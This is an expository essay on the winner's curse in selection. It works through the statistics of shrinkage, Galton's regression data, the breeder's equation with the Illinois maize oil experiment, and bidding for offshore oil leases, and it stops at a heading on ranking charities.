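# The winner's curse in selection: why the option that measures best is usually good but not as good as it looked

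## What happens when the highest measured value is chosen

When someone ranks options by an imperfect measurement and picks the top one, the measurement of that option is, on average, too high. This effect is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. It affects plant breeders who pick parents by the yield of a trial plot, oil companies that bid for drilling rights on a geologist's estimate, and web companies that keep whichever version of a page sold most in a test. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse when a single decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to guide their decisions. All of these are cases of regression toward the mean, a pattern that accompanies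 every imprecise measurement and that Francis Galton named in 1889 (Wainer, 2000).

An option that disappoints can still be an excellent choice. Whether it is good, whether it is as good as it looked, and whether it was the best available are separate questions. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give exact definitions for the last two in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to value the winning treatment in a randomized experiment. The overstatement is the chosen option's measured value minus its true value. The shortfall, which they call regret, is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value. They point out that the shortfall depends only on which option the chooser takes, not on the value assigned to it.

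Whether a choice is good and whether its score is accurate are separate questions, as two extreme cases show. If ten treatments are equally effective, picking the one with the highest score loses nothing, but the amount by which that score exceeds their common average is entirely luck. If someone instead picks a treatment at random, its score is right on average, so there is no overstatement. But if the treatments differ, a random pick makes no use of the information in the scores about which is better.

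### Measured value, true value and error

The true value, V, is what the chooser wants but cannot observe when choosing. The measured value, or proxy, U, is what the chooser sees and ranks by. The error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. For an exam, V might be a student's average mark over many equivalent papers, U the mark on the day, and X the luck of which questions came up.

The mean, m, is the ordinary average. The standard deviation, σ, is roughly the typical distance from the mean, and its square is the variance. When V and X vary independently, their variances add, so σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X².

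The correlation between U and V, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the measurement puts the options in exactly the right order. At 0, a higher measurement gives no reason to expect a higher true value, at least in the bell-curve setting used here. The reliability, r, is the share of the variance of U that comes from V, or σ_V²/σ_U². When V and X are independent, r equals ρ squared, so a correlation of 0.5 means a reliability of only 0.25, and three quarters of the variance among the measurements is error. Measuring the same options twice, with separate errors of the same size, gives an estimate of r without observing V, because the correlation between the two sets of measurements equals r.

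The last quantity needed is the expected maximum, e_n, which is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, derives it by noting that the largest of n draws lies below a value y only if all n draws do. If one draw falls below y with probability F(y), all n fall below y with probability F(y) raised to the power n. For example, a single draw falls below 3 about 99.87% of the time, so a thousand draws all fall below 3 only about 26% of the time. Grossmann averages numerically over the distribution of the maximum and gets an expected maximum of 3.24 for n = 1,000, with the actual maximum between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of samples.

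For smaller n, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the average distance between the largest and the smallest draw. By symmetry, that distance is twice the expected maximum (Cook, 2022, *Order statistics for normal distributions*), so halving the tabulated values gives e_n = 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. e_n grows slowly, and its growth keeps slowing. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises it only from 3.24 to about 4.9.

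### The normal case, step by step

Suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ_V, and that measurement errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_X, independent of the true values. If an option measures u, the best available estimate of its true value is E[V | U = u], the average true value of all options that measure u.

The excess is the sum of V − m and X. When σ_V = σ_X, these two parts have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the excess. An option that measures 20 points above the mean is worth 10 points above it on average, and the other 10 points are due to luck.

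When the two standard deviations differ, V accounts for a share r of the excess and X for the rest. To see this, write the true value as a straight-line function of the measurement plus a remainder:

V = m + b(U − m) + ε

Choose the slope b so that the remainder ε has no correlation with U. This requires b to equal the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of U. (Covariance is correlation before anyone has divided by the standard deviations.) The covariance of V + X with V is just σ_V², since X is independent of V and adds nothing. So b = σ_V²/σ_U² = r. Normal quantities have the special property that, if they vary jointly in this way and have no correlation, they are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero at every value of U, which leaves

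E[V | U = u] = m + r(u − m).

In educational testing this is Kelley's equation, the subject of Wainer's article. The best estimate of an examinee's true score is the observed score moved toward the mean of the examinee's group, and the less reliable the test, the further it moves. This adjustment is generally called shrinkage. If the reliability r is 1, the estimate equals the observed score, and if r is 0, it equals the group mean.

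Measured values have mean m and standard deviation σ_U, so when the option with the highest U is chosen from n options, its measured value averages m + σ_U e_n. The remainder ε is independent of U, so choosing by U alone doesn't change the average of ε. The winner's true value therefore averages m + rσ_U e_n, which equals m + ρσ_V e_n because rσ_U = ρσ_V. The best true value among the n options averages m + σ_V e_n. On average, then, the measurement overstates the winner's true value by (1 − r)σ_U e_n, and the winner falls short of the best option by (1 − ρ)σ_V e_n.

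Statisticians have known the central step for decades. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses it to speed up searches through large databases and credits it to David and Galambos. Pham's version is slightly more general, because U need not estimate V or even have the same units. The slope becomes ρσ_V/σ_U, and the winner is still worth m + ρσ_V e_n on average. The shortfall is still meaningful in this version, but the overstatement is meaningful only after the measurement has been converted into a prediction of V.

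### A thousand candidates and seventeen candidates

In this example, candidates' true values average 100 points with a standard deviation of 10. One employer measures a thousand candidates with a test that correlates 0.5 with true value, so the measured values have a standard deviation of 20 and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 17.3. A second employer measures only seventeen candidates, but with a test that correlates 0.9 with true value. The table gives average results, rounded to whole points.

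| | Formula | 1,000 candidates, ρ = 0.5 | 17 candidates, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value of the winner | m + σ_U e_n | 165 | 120 |
| True value of the winner | m + ρσ_V e_n | 116 | 116 |
| True value of the best available | m + σ_V e_n | 132 | 118 |
| Overstatement | (1 − r)σ_U e_n | 49 | 4 |
| Shortfall | (1 − ρ)σ_V e_n | 16 | 2 |

The first employer's winner measures 3.24 standard deviations of U above the mean and is truly about 1.62 standard deviations of V above it. These figures can't be compared directly because their units differ. In points, the winner looked 65 better than average and is 16 better, so only a quarter of the apparent advantage was real, as a reliability of 0.25 implies.

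The winner is still a good pick. Its true value averages 116, which is roughly the 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 points. It has about a 3% chance of being below the average candidate, compared with 50% for a candidate chosen at random, and about a 20% chance of being in the true top 1%.

The winner is almost certainly not the best candidate available, because a candidate with a true value of 116 has about fifty of the thousand above it. The numbers also illustrate an identity that Berman and colleagues prove for every single selection, without assuming normal distributions. The winner measured 49 points above its own true value and 33 above the true value of the best candidate (32.4 before rounding), and the difference between those gaps is the shortfall of 16.

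The second employer needs seventeen candidates because solving 0.9 × e_n = 1.62 gives an expected maximum of 1.80. Cook's table lists 1.63 for twelve draws and 1.93 for twenty-three, and the approximation in the same article gives 1.80 for seventeen. The two employers' hires are equally good on average, but the second employer gets a score that is nearly right and a hire who is nearly the best of the group. If the better test is an average of repeated runs of the worse one, with independent errors each time, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about thirteen runs per candidate. The second employer then needs around 220 runs in all, compared with a thousand for the first.

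How far a wider search can stand in for a better measurement depends on the product ρe_n, the winner's average true value in standard deviations of V above the mean:

| | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

Choosing from ten options measured at ρ = 0.9 gives a better pick on average than choosing from a hundred measured at 0.5, and a much better one than choosing from a thousand measured at 0.3. But every row rises from left to right. In this model, searching more options never makes the pick worse on average, as long as ρ is above zero. The overstatement and the shortfall also grow with the search, both in proportion to e_n.

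### Why an unbiased measurement comes out too high

Selection can have this effect even though the test is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero and the average of U given V is V. If the first employer's winner sat the test again a hundred times, the average of the new scores would be close to that candidate's true value. But an employer choosing a candidate knows the score and wants to estimate the true value, which requires a different average, that of V given U.

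Some candidates who scored 120 on the first employer's test are truly worth 110 and had 10 points of good luck, while others are truly worth 130 and had 10 points of bad luck. Good and bad luck of that size are equally likely, but people truly worth 110, one standard deviation above the mean, are about 55 times as common as people truly worth 130, three standard deviations above it. The lucky candidates therefore outnumber the unlucky ones by the same ratio, and the average true value of everyone who scored 120 is 105.

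Selection produces a bias even without such a crowd of mediocre options. If two options have exactly the same true value, the one with the larger error is chosen, and the larger of two errors averages 0.56 standard deviations above zero. Berman and colleagues state the general point that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

For errors of a given size, the overstatement is greatest when the options are equal. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), which deals with choosing among competing models by their accumulated scores, proves that differences in true means can only reduce the bias. When one option is truly better, errors decide the choice less often. The shortfall, by contrast, is zero when all options are equal, because no choice can be wrong. It also shrinks when the options differ so much that errors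 rarely change their order. In the normal model, with the size of the errors fixed, the shortfall is largest when ρ is about 0.62.

The first of two remedies is to report m + r(u − m) instead of u. This estimate is the average true value of all the options that measure u, so selecting options by u does not bias it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) showed this by simulating experiments and selecting those whose estimated effect passed a threshold for statistical significance. The raw estimates of the selected experiments were too high on average, while the shrunken ones showed no average bias, wherever the threshold was set. This result assumes a correct prior, meaning the right distribution of true values before anyone measures. If m or r is wrong, the shrunken estimates may be biased.

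The second remedy is to measure the winner again on held-out data, which played no part in the selection. The first employer's winner would average 116 on a fresh test, which matches the winner's average true value. But held-out data cannot help the employer choose. Suppose that each candidate's score is an average over many test items, and that the employer holds back half of the items. The correlation between the score on the remaining half and true value drops from 0.5 to about 0.38, and the winner's average true value drops from 116 to 112.

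### When the highest measurement is the right choice

The option with the highest measurement is still the best choice here, even though its measurement is, on average, the most inflated. The expected true value, m + r(u − m), rises with u as long as r is above zero, so shrinkage toward the mean doesn't change the order of the options, and the one that measured highest also has the highest expected true value. In the normal model, even a cautious chooser should pick it, because a higher u raises the whole range of likely values of V without widening it.

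The argument works without normal distributions, as long as E[V | U = u] rises with u and all the options share one prior and one distribution of errors, so that a single curve converts every measurement into an expected value. If the options have different curves, the one that measures highest may not have the highest expected value. Suppose one candidate scores 120 on a test with reliability 0.25, and another from the same population scores 112 on a test with reliability 0.8. Their expected true values are 105 and just under 110, so the second candidate is the better choice.

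This matters most when the alternative is to keep what one already has. Suppose the first employer has someone in the post whose true value, after years of observation, is known to be 125. The top applicant scored 165, so an employer who compared the two numbers directly would replace the incumbent and lose about 9 points on average. The applicant was still the right one to pick from the thousand, because the overstatement affected every applicant's score according to the same rule. It did harm only when the score was compared with the incumbent's value, which was not inflated.

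### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses five assumptions, and in practice each of them can fail.

It assumes that the true values differ. If they don't, r is zero and the options' ranking reflects only luck. Companies bidding for the same oil lease are close to this case, since the oil in the ground is the same whoever wins. It also assumes that errors are equally large for every option, but someone comparing charities may have years of data on one and only a rough guess about another.

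The normal shape of the errors matters more than it seems to. Under a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that a higher measurement always raises the expected value of V. This can change when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Past some point, an extremely high measurement is then mainly evidence of a large error, and E[V | U = u] can stop rising and fall back toward the mean. When that happens, both the formula and the advice to choose the highest measurement fail.

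X dropped out of the covariance because the error was independent of the true value. Without independence, the covariance of U and V is σ_V² plus the covariance of V and X. The second term is negative if worse options tend to get more favorable errors. If it is also larger in magnitude than σ_V², U and V are negatively correlated, and picking the option with the highest measurement is typically worse than picking one at random.

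The last assumption is that selection happens once, on fresh data. If a chooser makes small variations on the winner, scores them on the same data and again keeps the best, the errors in each round are no longer independent of those in earlier rounds. A quirk of the data that favoured the first winner can also favour its variations, so the measured value may keep rising for many rounds after the true value has stopped.

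## Breeding plants from the best parents

Breeders choose parents for something they can measure, such as seed size, and the offspring usually have less of it than the parents did. Francis Galton called this regression in his 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He had first seen it in sweet peas. The largest seeds in his experiment were 0.21 inches across, and their offspring averaged 0.175 inches. The smallest were 0.15 inches across, and their offspring averaged 0.153. Overall, an extra unit of diameter in the parent seed went with an extra third of a unit in its offspring.

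### The heights of parents and their children

Galton wanted the same kind of evidence about people, so he offered prizes for family records and obtained the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the same scale as the men's, then averaged each couple's two heights to get what he called the mid-parent. The population average was 68¼ inches. When the mid-parent was 3 inches above that, the children were on average 2 inches above it. The children of short couples were likewise about two thirds as far below the average as their parents. The line that predicts children's heights from mid-parents' heights therefore has a slope of two thirds.

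Each generation had as many very tall and very short people as the one before, even though this shrinking of height advantages seems to imply that people should become more alike. By that reasoning, an advantage of 3 inches would shrink to 2 in the next generation, then to 1.3, then to 0.9, and soon everyone would be close to 68¼ inches.

Galton found part of the answer by reading his table in the other direction. Children who were 3 inches above average had mid-parents who averaged only 1 inch above it, so the reverse slope is one third, not the three halves you would get by inverting the first slope. Each slope is the same covariance divided by a different variance. The average of two unrelated heights has half the variance of a single height, so the slope for predicting children from mid-parents is twice the slope for predicting mid-parents from children. There are also far more couples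 near the average than very tall ones, so most very tall people are the unusually tall children of moderately tall parents, and they make up for the children of very tall couples who are shorter than their parents.

The reverse slope is also evidence against Galton's explanation of regression. He thought that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group and dilute the effect of the parents' height. But parents' heights also regress toward the average, and parents inherit nothing from their children. An imperfect correlation is enough to produce regression in both directions.

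Children of similar parents also differ from one another, which is the rest of the answer. Half of the population was within 1.7 inches of the general average, and half of the children of similar couples were within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. The squares of these distances add like variances. The population starts at 1.7² = 2.89. Averaging two parents halves this to about 1.44, and regression, which shrinks deviations to two thirds of their size, multiplies it by four ninths, leaving 0.64. The differences among children of similar parents add 1.5² = 2.25, which brings the total back to 2.89.

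This balance is stable. If some generation had twice the usual variance, 5.78, the same steps would reduce it to 3.53 in the next generation and 3.03 in the one after that. Galton compared the balance to a weight hanging from a spring, which pulls harder the further the weight drops.

### The breeder's equation

A breeder upsets the balance by letting only some of the plants reproduce. The next generation then varies around a new average, which the breeder's equation predicts:

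R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the selected parents exceed the population average on the measured trait. The response, R, is how far their offspring exceed that average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from differences in what plants pass on.

This equation is the formula for E[V | U] with different names for its terms. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, credits it to the geneticist Lush and writes the measured trait as a breeding value plus noise. The breeding value is V, the part that parents on average pass on, and the noise is X, which includes soil, weather and measurement error. Heritability, h², is then the reliability r, and h is the correlation ρ between measurement and breeding value. Averaging m + r(u − m) over the selected parents gives m + h²S as their average breeding value.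 Their offspring inherit that average but not the parents' noise. The offspring's own noise averages zero, so their measured traits also average m + h²S.

The slope from mid-parents to offspring therefore estimates heritability, and biologists still use it this way, for example in *Are Ponto‐Caspian species able to cross salinity barriers?*, a study of a small crustacean. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) gives a heritability of about 0.8 for human height, while the slope in Galton's data is two thirds. Measurement error could explain the gap. Galton often didn't know whether people had kept their shoes on, and he reckoned that half of the recorded heights were off by more than two thirds of an inch. Errors of that size make up about 15% of the variance in his heights, which would lower the slope from 0.8 to 0.68. The close match with Galton's slope may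 be partly luck, because families also share food and homes, which can raise the slope.

Suppose the plants in a field average 100 units, the breeder keeps a group averaging 110, and h² is 0.4. Then S = 10 and R = 4, so the offspring average 104. The measurements overstated the group's advantage as parents by 6 units. A breeder who could see breeding values directly and kept the same proportion of plants would have gained 6.3 units, which is 2.3 more.

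If h² and S stay the same, the breeder can repeat this every year:

| Round of selection | Field average | Selected parents | Their offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 104 |
| 2 | 104 | 114 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | 118 | 112 |
| 10 | 136 | 146 | 140 |

The gains accumulate because the offspring of the second round regress toward 104 rather than the original 100. The 6 units of luck disappear each time, but the 4 units of breeding value remain, so the new generation varies around 104.

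Ten rounds of selection with sixty plants each use 600 plants in total, but a single round could not get this far in any real field. If the breeder keeps the best fifth, an S of 10 implies that measured values have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so an average of 140 is 5.6 standard deviations above the original one. Only about one plant in a hundred million in the original field would even measure that high. To find a plant with an expected breeding value of 140, the breeder would need an expected maximum e_n of 14, which requires around 10⁴⁴ plants.

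### A century of selecting maize for oil

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins, an agronomist at the University of Illinois, began selecting maize for the oil content of its kernels. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) describes the method. Kernels from the same ear are similar in composition, while ears differ widely, so the researchers could analyse a few rows of kernels and plant the rest of the ear. They started with 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White, whose oil content averaged 4.70% and ranged from 3.84% to 6.02%. They planted the 24 ears richest in oil in an isolated plot, then each year planted the richest ears from the previous harvest. According to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007), the researchers kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment.

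The researchers also planted the 12 ears with the least oil and bred that strain for low oil. Comparing the two strains let them account for the weather, which could raise or lower the oil content of both in a given year. To rule out differences in soil as well, they planted kernels from both strains in the same hills. In 1899, they compared 85 pairs of ears from these hills, and the ear from low-oil seed had more oil in only four pairs.

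After ten generations the high-oil strain averaged 7.37% oil, more than the richest of the original ears, and the low-oil strain averaged 2.66%. The Maize News Letter's *Illinois chemical strains* gives averages of 15.36% and 1.01% for generation 50. Dudley reports field trials in which generation 100 of the high-oil strain reached 22.4%, though *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives a rounder figure of 20%. The high-oil strain completed its 106th generation in 2005.

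Judging by a comparison that Dudley cites, the standard deviation among the original ears was about 0.41 percentage points, so 22.4% is about 43 standard deviations above the original average. Like Burr's White, the Beijing High Oil population changed greatly under selection, going from 4.71% to 15.55% oil in only 18 cycles, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*.

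Progress in the high-oil strain slowed little, if at all. Dudley reports an average gain of 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 over generations 59 to 100, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of the first figure. But the realized heritability, the gain per unit of selection differential, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88.

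The breeder's equation explains how heritability could fall much further than the gain did. A gain of 0.22 at a heritability of 0.50 requires parents about 0.44 points above average, while a gain of 0.16 at 0.08 requires parents about 2 points above average. About half of the selected ears' apparent advantage reached the next generation at first, but less than a tenth did later. The high-oil ears had come to differ more from one another, so the selected ones stood out more, but most of that extra difference was not heritable.

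### Where the variation came from

Selection could go so far beyond the original range because many genes affect oil content and the versions that raise it were uncommon in Burr's White. One of Dudley's estimates is 54 genes, with the favourable version of each at a frequency of about a quarter. Every plant has two copies of each gene, so an average plant would carry 27 favourable copies out of a possible 108. If plants inherited the genes independently, fewer than one plant in a million would carry even half of the possible 108. Selection makes the favourable versions more common, and crossing then produces combinations that no plant in the original field had.

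Geneticists disagree about how much else contributed. Hill attributes the response mainly to variation among the founding plants and partly to new mutations. Dudley also finds evidence that genes interact, so a gene with little effect in the original variety may matter more once selection has changed the others.

### When the gains shrink

The ten-generation example kept h² constant, but the breeder's equation is only guaranteed to hold for the first generation. Selection changes how common each version of a gene is, and breeding from a few parents loses some versions altogether. Suppose the breeder in the example keeps the equivalent of 12 unrelated parents, so inbreeding removes about 1/24 of the genetic variance each generation. Ten rounds then yield about 34 units instead of 40. For traits affected by very many genes, Hill gives a rule that the original variation can yield a total of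 about 2N times the first generation's gain, where N is the effective number of parents. Here that is 24 × 4 = 96 units, and any further gain has to come from new mutations.

Dudley reports that the low-oil strain in Illinois stopped making progress after generation 76, by which time there was hardly any oil left to remove. But in the high-oil strain, researchers found no significant change in genetic variance between generations 69 and 98, even though the plants were by then highly inbred.

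Houchmandzadeh shows that the gain is reliably h² times S only if breeding values and noise are both normally distributed. In a mixture of two breeds, the measured values can look like a single bell curve even though the ratio of the gain to S changes with the selection cutoff, so a breeder who sees only the measurements may not notice.

### Traits that get worse

Selection also changes traits that nobody selected for. If W is the breeding value for a second trait, its expected change is S times the covariance of W and U, divided by the variance of U. The change is negative when plants that measure high on the first trait tend to carry genes that lower the second.

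In the high-oil strain of the Illinois maize, oil rose from 16.1% to 22.4% of the kernel between generations 65 and 100, while starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. The researchers also bred a sister strain for protein. After ten generations, its grain was nearly a third richer in protein than the original variety. But because it yielded less grain, an acre of it produced only about an eighth more protein than an acre of ordinary maize, by Smith's estimate for one season.

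Chickens bred for meat are a more serious case. When researchers raised a 1957 strain and a 2001 commercial strain in the same trial, the older birds weighed 0.81 kg at eight weeks and the newer ones 3.95 kg. Hill, who reports the trial, attributes at least 80% of such differences to genes. Over the same decades, the birds' legs weakened and fewer birds survived. Breeders have since given more weight to leg quality and survival when choosing parents, and both have improved.

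## Bidding for oil leases

Breeders gain from selection because plants differ in what they pass on. When several companies bid for one oil lease, they are all estimating the value of the same thing, so the highest estimate is simply the one with the most favourable error. *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, a 1971 paper by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), described the consequences and gave the winner's curse its name. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, a history in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, the engineers had to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco won every lease it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years.

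The engineers also looked at the industry's earnings in the Gulf of Mexico, where the US government auctions drilling rights. Leaving out the years before 1950, when land was cheaper, they estimated that companies had earned less there than they would have from a credit union. Their explanation was that a company tends to win the leases it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, even if its estimates are right on average across all the leases it bids on. Oren and Williams (1975), in *On Competitive Bidding*, modeled this hypothesis formally and showed that it holds much more generally.

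### One lease, many estimates

Companies are not allowed to drill exploratory wells before a sale. They typically share the cost of a seismic survey, and each company then interprets the data for itself. The interpretations vary so much that companies with the same survey pursue different tracts (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003, *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*). Each company submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the lease and pays what it bid.

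Economists call this a common-value auction, because the item is worth the same to every bidder, though none knows how much. Real leases fit this model only approximately, since one company may drill more cheaply than another. But Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, found that bids for offshore leases were consistent with common values.

In the general formulas, the n options are now n estimates of the same lease. True value doesn't vary among them, so σ_V = 0, the reliability r is zero, and all the variation in the estimates is error. The winner's average true value, m + rσ_U e_n, becomes m. Every other bidder would have got the same value, so the shortfall is zero and selecting the highest estimate gains nothing. The winning estimate is still too high on average, because the overstatement, (1 − r)σ_U e_n, becomes σ_X e_n, the full expected maximum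 of the errors.

Suppose a lease is worth $10 million and ten companies estimate its value with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $3 million. The highest estimate averages $14.6 million. If every company bids its estimate, each wins one time in ten and loses an average of $4.6 million when it does. On the leases it fails to win, its estimates average about half a million dollars too low. Its errors therefore average zero across all the leases, and a company that checked its geologists' full record would find no bias.

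A company that could see all ten estimates would do best to average them, which would cut the standard deviation of the error to less than $1 million. The auction gives the lease to the company with the highest estimate. Partnerships recover some of the lost information. If the ten companies formed five pairs and each pair averaged its two estimates, the errors would be smaller and the winner would be the highest of five estimates rather than ten, so the overstatement would fall from $4.6 million to $2.5 million. Offshore bidders often formed partnerships, but in late 1975 the government barred the eight largest oil producers from bidding with one another, on the grounds that joint bidding lowered prices.

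### How far below the estimate to bid

The remedy is to bid less than the estimate, which economists call bid shading. A company doesn't know its error, but it can work out what winning would imply about it. The winner's error is the largest of n errors, which averages σ_X e_n, so if the company has no other information about the lease,

E[V | U = u, and u is the highest of n] = u − σ_X e_n.

The correction grows with the number of bidders because beating more rivals is evidence of a larger error. A company that has outbid one rival has probably overestimated, by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, and the average rises to 1.87 standard deviations for a company that has outbid nineteen.

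Subtracting σ_X e_n lets a company break even on average. To make a profit it has to bid lower still, and how much lower depends on its rivals, who face the same problem. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules from which no bidder gains by departing alone. With normal errors and no prior information about the lease, there is an equilibrium in which every company subtracts the same amount,

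c = σ_X(e_n + v_n/e_n),

where v_n is the variance of the largest of n standard normal draws. If a company subtracts slightly less than c, it pays slightly more for every lease that it would have won anyway, and it wins a few extra leases. At c the cost and the gain are equal. The first term in the formula corrects the overestimate, and the second is the winner's average profit.

For the $10 million lease, the results in millions of dollars are:

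| Bidders | Highest estimate, on average | Reduction needed to break even | Equilibrium reduction | Winning bid in equilibrium, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 9.6 |

More competition can raise or lower the amount a company should bid. With few rivals, a company can bid very low and still hope to win, so a third or fourth bidder forces it to bid closer to its estimate. Beyond four bidders, the winner's overestimate, which grows with the number of bidders, matters more, and each company should bid less as rivals join. The winning bid still rises because it comes from a higher estimate, but it stays below $10 million on average.

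Errors in estimating oil tend to multiply rather than add. In AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, Capen recalled that the Arco engineers used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. Correcting an estimate then means dividing it. If one standard deviation of error is a factor of two, the highest of four estimates is typically about twice the true value, and the highest of ten is nearly three times the true value.

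Kagel (2003) points out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that economists use the term "winner's curse" in two ways. Some mean the overstatement, which is present in every row of the table even though nobody there loses money on average. Others mean the losses of bidders who fail to allow for it. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, meant the losses when he wrote that the winner's curse cannot occur if all the bidders are rational. Economists agree that the overstatement occurs but disagree over whether real bidders correct for it.

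### Jars of coins and laboratory auctions

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested this on 419 business students in twelve classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four items, such as a jar of 800 pennies or a collection of paper clips with a stated value per clip. Every item was worth $8.00, but the students didn't know that. Groups ranged from 4 to 26 bidders, and the researchers told students how many people they were bidding against. They also offered a $2 prize for the closest estimate of each item's value.

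The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. But the winning bid averaged $10.01, which was $2.01 more than the true value of $8.00, and the average winning bid was above $8.00 in 26 of the 48 auctions. The number of rivals had no significant effect on what an individual student bid, so the highest bid rose by about 18 cents with each additional bidder. Students who were less certain of the value also barely lowered their bids, by only about three cents for each extra dollar in their range of plausible values.

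This is weak evidence about oil companies. A few extremely high bids raised the average a lot, and the students didn't learn any results until all four auctions were over. Kagel, an economist who ran many of the later experiments, describes auctions that gave bidders a chance to learn. The experimenters drew the item's value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate that could be wrong by no more than a known amount. Bidders started with some cash, saw all the bids and the true value after each round, and had to stop if they ran out of money.

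Inexperienced bidders still overpaid. In their first nine rounds, winners lost $2.57 on average, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90, and about 41% of the participants went bankrupt. People who had taken part before did better in groups of three or four, where winners earned $4.32 against an equilibrium profit of $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost 54 cents on average when they could have earned $4.82. They had bid more aggressively against more rivals, when in theory they should have bid less aggressively. Kagel concludes that they had learned how to bid in a particular setting without learning why that way of bidding worked.

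Hansen and Lott objected that reckless bidding can be rational for someone who can't lose more than a small starting balance. But that incentive should be stronger in small groups, and the overbidding happened in the large groups. Lind and Plott also got similar results after almost eliminating bankruptcies. Construction professionals did no better than students in an auction where the lowest bid won and the danger was underestimating costs. That makes it harder to dismiss the results as a beginner's mistake, though a construction manager in a laboratory doesn't have the staff or records that a company uses to prepare a real bid.

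### What the leases earned

Many economists doubted that oil companies would keep making such an expensive mistake. Kagel reports another explanation for the engineers' claim, that a company might say everyone was overpaying so that its rivals would bid less. Bazerman and Samuelson themselves called the field evidence sketchy. They cited estimates from the 1970s that the government had received roughly the full value of its offshore tracts, which would leave the companies with neither large losses nor large profits.

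Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, used drilling and production records to estimate what leases sold between 1954 and 1969 had earned. Companies disagreed about the value of leases in unexplored areas. The winning bid averaged $607 an acre in 1972 dollars, $288 more than the next highest bid or, where there was no other bid, the government's minimum. Profits fell as the number of bidders rose, and leases that attracted seven or more bidders lost money on average.

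That looks like the failure seen in the laboratory, but companies that correct properly could produce the same pattern, because they bid without knowing how many others will. A company that expects four bidders subtracts enough from its estimate to offset an average overestimate of 1.03 standard deviations, but if eight bid, the winner's overestimate averages 1.42. Companies would then do badly on leases that drew more bids than expected and well on leases that drew fewer, even if their bids were right on average.

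Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter avoided this problem by counting potential bidders, meaning large companies that had bid on the tract or nearby. Companies could observe this interest in advance because they hired scouts to watch their rivals' surveys. The study covered 1,260 tracts that received bids between 1954 and 1970, with production records up to 1991. The winning bid averaged $6.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the average tract earned $4.3 million more than that after royalties and drilling costs. Average profits did not differ significantly between tracts with up to six potential bidders and tracts with more.

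These profits were calculated before subtracting the cost of surveys and preparing bids, which came to several hundred thousand dollars per company for each tract, including the tracts it lost. Subtracting these costs may leave little profit. The engineers had also judged the Gulf's returns in 1971, when many of these leases had years of production ahead of them. The later study valued the oil at sale-date prices, but the higher prices that followed may have led companies to extract more than they had expected.

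The same records show the overstatement directly. Hendricks and colleagues compared all the tracts on which a large company bid a given amount with the tracts it won at that amount. For bids of $1 million, the tracts won were worth less on average than the full set, by about $2 million where competition was low and about $5 million where it was high. The theory predicts both the gap and its increase with more rivals.

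Most of the large companies had allowed for the winner's curse. At nearly every size of bid, the tracts they won were worth more on average than they had paid, and the researchers could reject a model in which companies ignored what winning implied about a tract's value. On the more competitive tracts, bids were close to the equilibrium prediction over most of their range. On the less competitive ones, companies bid too much when they bid high, apparently because they had overestimated the tracts' value. Texaco did worse than the others. Even counting the tracts it lost, those it bid on were worth less on average than its bids.

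## Ranking investment projects and charities by estimated value

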